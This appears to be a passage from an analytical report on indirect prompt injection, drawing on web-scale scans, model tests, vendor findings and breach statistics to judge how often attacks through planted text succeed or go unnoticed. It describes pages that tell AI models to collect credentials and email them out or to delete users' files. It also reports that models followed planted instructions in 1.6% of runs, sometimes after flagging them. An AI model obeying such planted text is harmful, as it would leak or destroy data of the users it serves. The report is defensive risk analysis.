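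Two scans of the public web give a better idea of the instructions people actually plant in web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 known phrases, then checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million pages. Cases from two search engines that index internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

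Few of these instructions would worry the buyer's company. Website operators wrote about 81% of those in the main scan for their own sites. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% came from visitors' comments. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content from AI, 3,000 to detect AI visitors and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Most of the text was invisible to human readers. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the text, which suggests that people mostly copy each other.

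The team also tested 100 of the planted texts on 13 models, asking each model only to summarise the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. In six runs, the model flagged the planted instruction but still followed it. The models had no tools, so these rates don't directly apply to an agent that reads mail and sends replies.

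Google searched the same public archive specifically for malicious intent. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few attempts to steal data. Hardly any used the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Some pages told assistants to collect credentials and email them to an address, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Others told them to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. In the same week, the security company Forcepoint reported examples on live websites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

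Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 in Google's scans. At that rate they would triple in a year, but three months is a short period and Google did not publish the underlying counts. Google expects more attacks because AI systems have become more capable and criminals can now automate attacks on them.

Breach reports are of limited help in this comparison. IBM classes one in four malicious breaches as "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, so the victims may not have had an assistant. For attacks on AI systems, IBM gives average losses of $5.89 million from prompt injection and $6.07 million from model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data. The difference probably means little, because the 120 or so affected organisations are split among several types of attack. Average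 losses also don't show how often prompt injection happened.

Verizon's figures describe how attackers got in, and a theft through planted text could fall under several of the report's categories. An investigator might record an attack like EchoLeak as an exploited software flaw, because EchoLeak has a CVE number, and one like Cline's as a supplier breach. The data also comes from 2025, before many companies had given agents access to their mail.

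### What could have gone unnoticed

Web scans miss the places that matter most to the buyer. A planted email to her, or a file that a supplier shares with her department, won't appear in a public archive. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, because they searched for known phrases in text and would miss unusual wording, most other languages and instructions inside images. A website can also show planted text only to AI visitors and an ordinary page to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues mention that *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reports disguised and changing instructions in the team's own monitoring data.

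Inside a company, the evidence may be just as hard to find. The assistant uses a valid account to open files its user may read, the answer can look normal, and the data may leave through the vendor's servers. The arithmetic for the test with no successes in 720 attempts also helps estimate how many thefts could have gone unreported. If attackers have stolen data through flaws like these *N* times, and each theft has an independent chance *d* of becoming public, the chance that none has become public stays above 5% as long as *N* is below about 3/*d*. By that threshold, a public record with no thefts would be compatible with up to 28 thefts if one in ten came to light, and up to 298 if one in a hundred did. Nobody knows the real value of *d*, but it should be higher when vendors search their own logs after a report.

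Extortion is hard to hide, however. Cl0p's victims learned of the MOVEit thefts partly because the group demanded money and published names. If criminals had used planted text to extort companies on that scale, some victims would almost certainly have found out how the data was stolen. Attackers also have little reason to experiment with assistants while unpatched software and stolen passwords still work well.

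Small thefts whose value depends on secrecy are the most likely to be missing from the record. For example, a supplier who obtained a rival's quote would bid slightly lower and win the order. The buyer would see only a good price, so her company would not know it had a breach to report.
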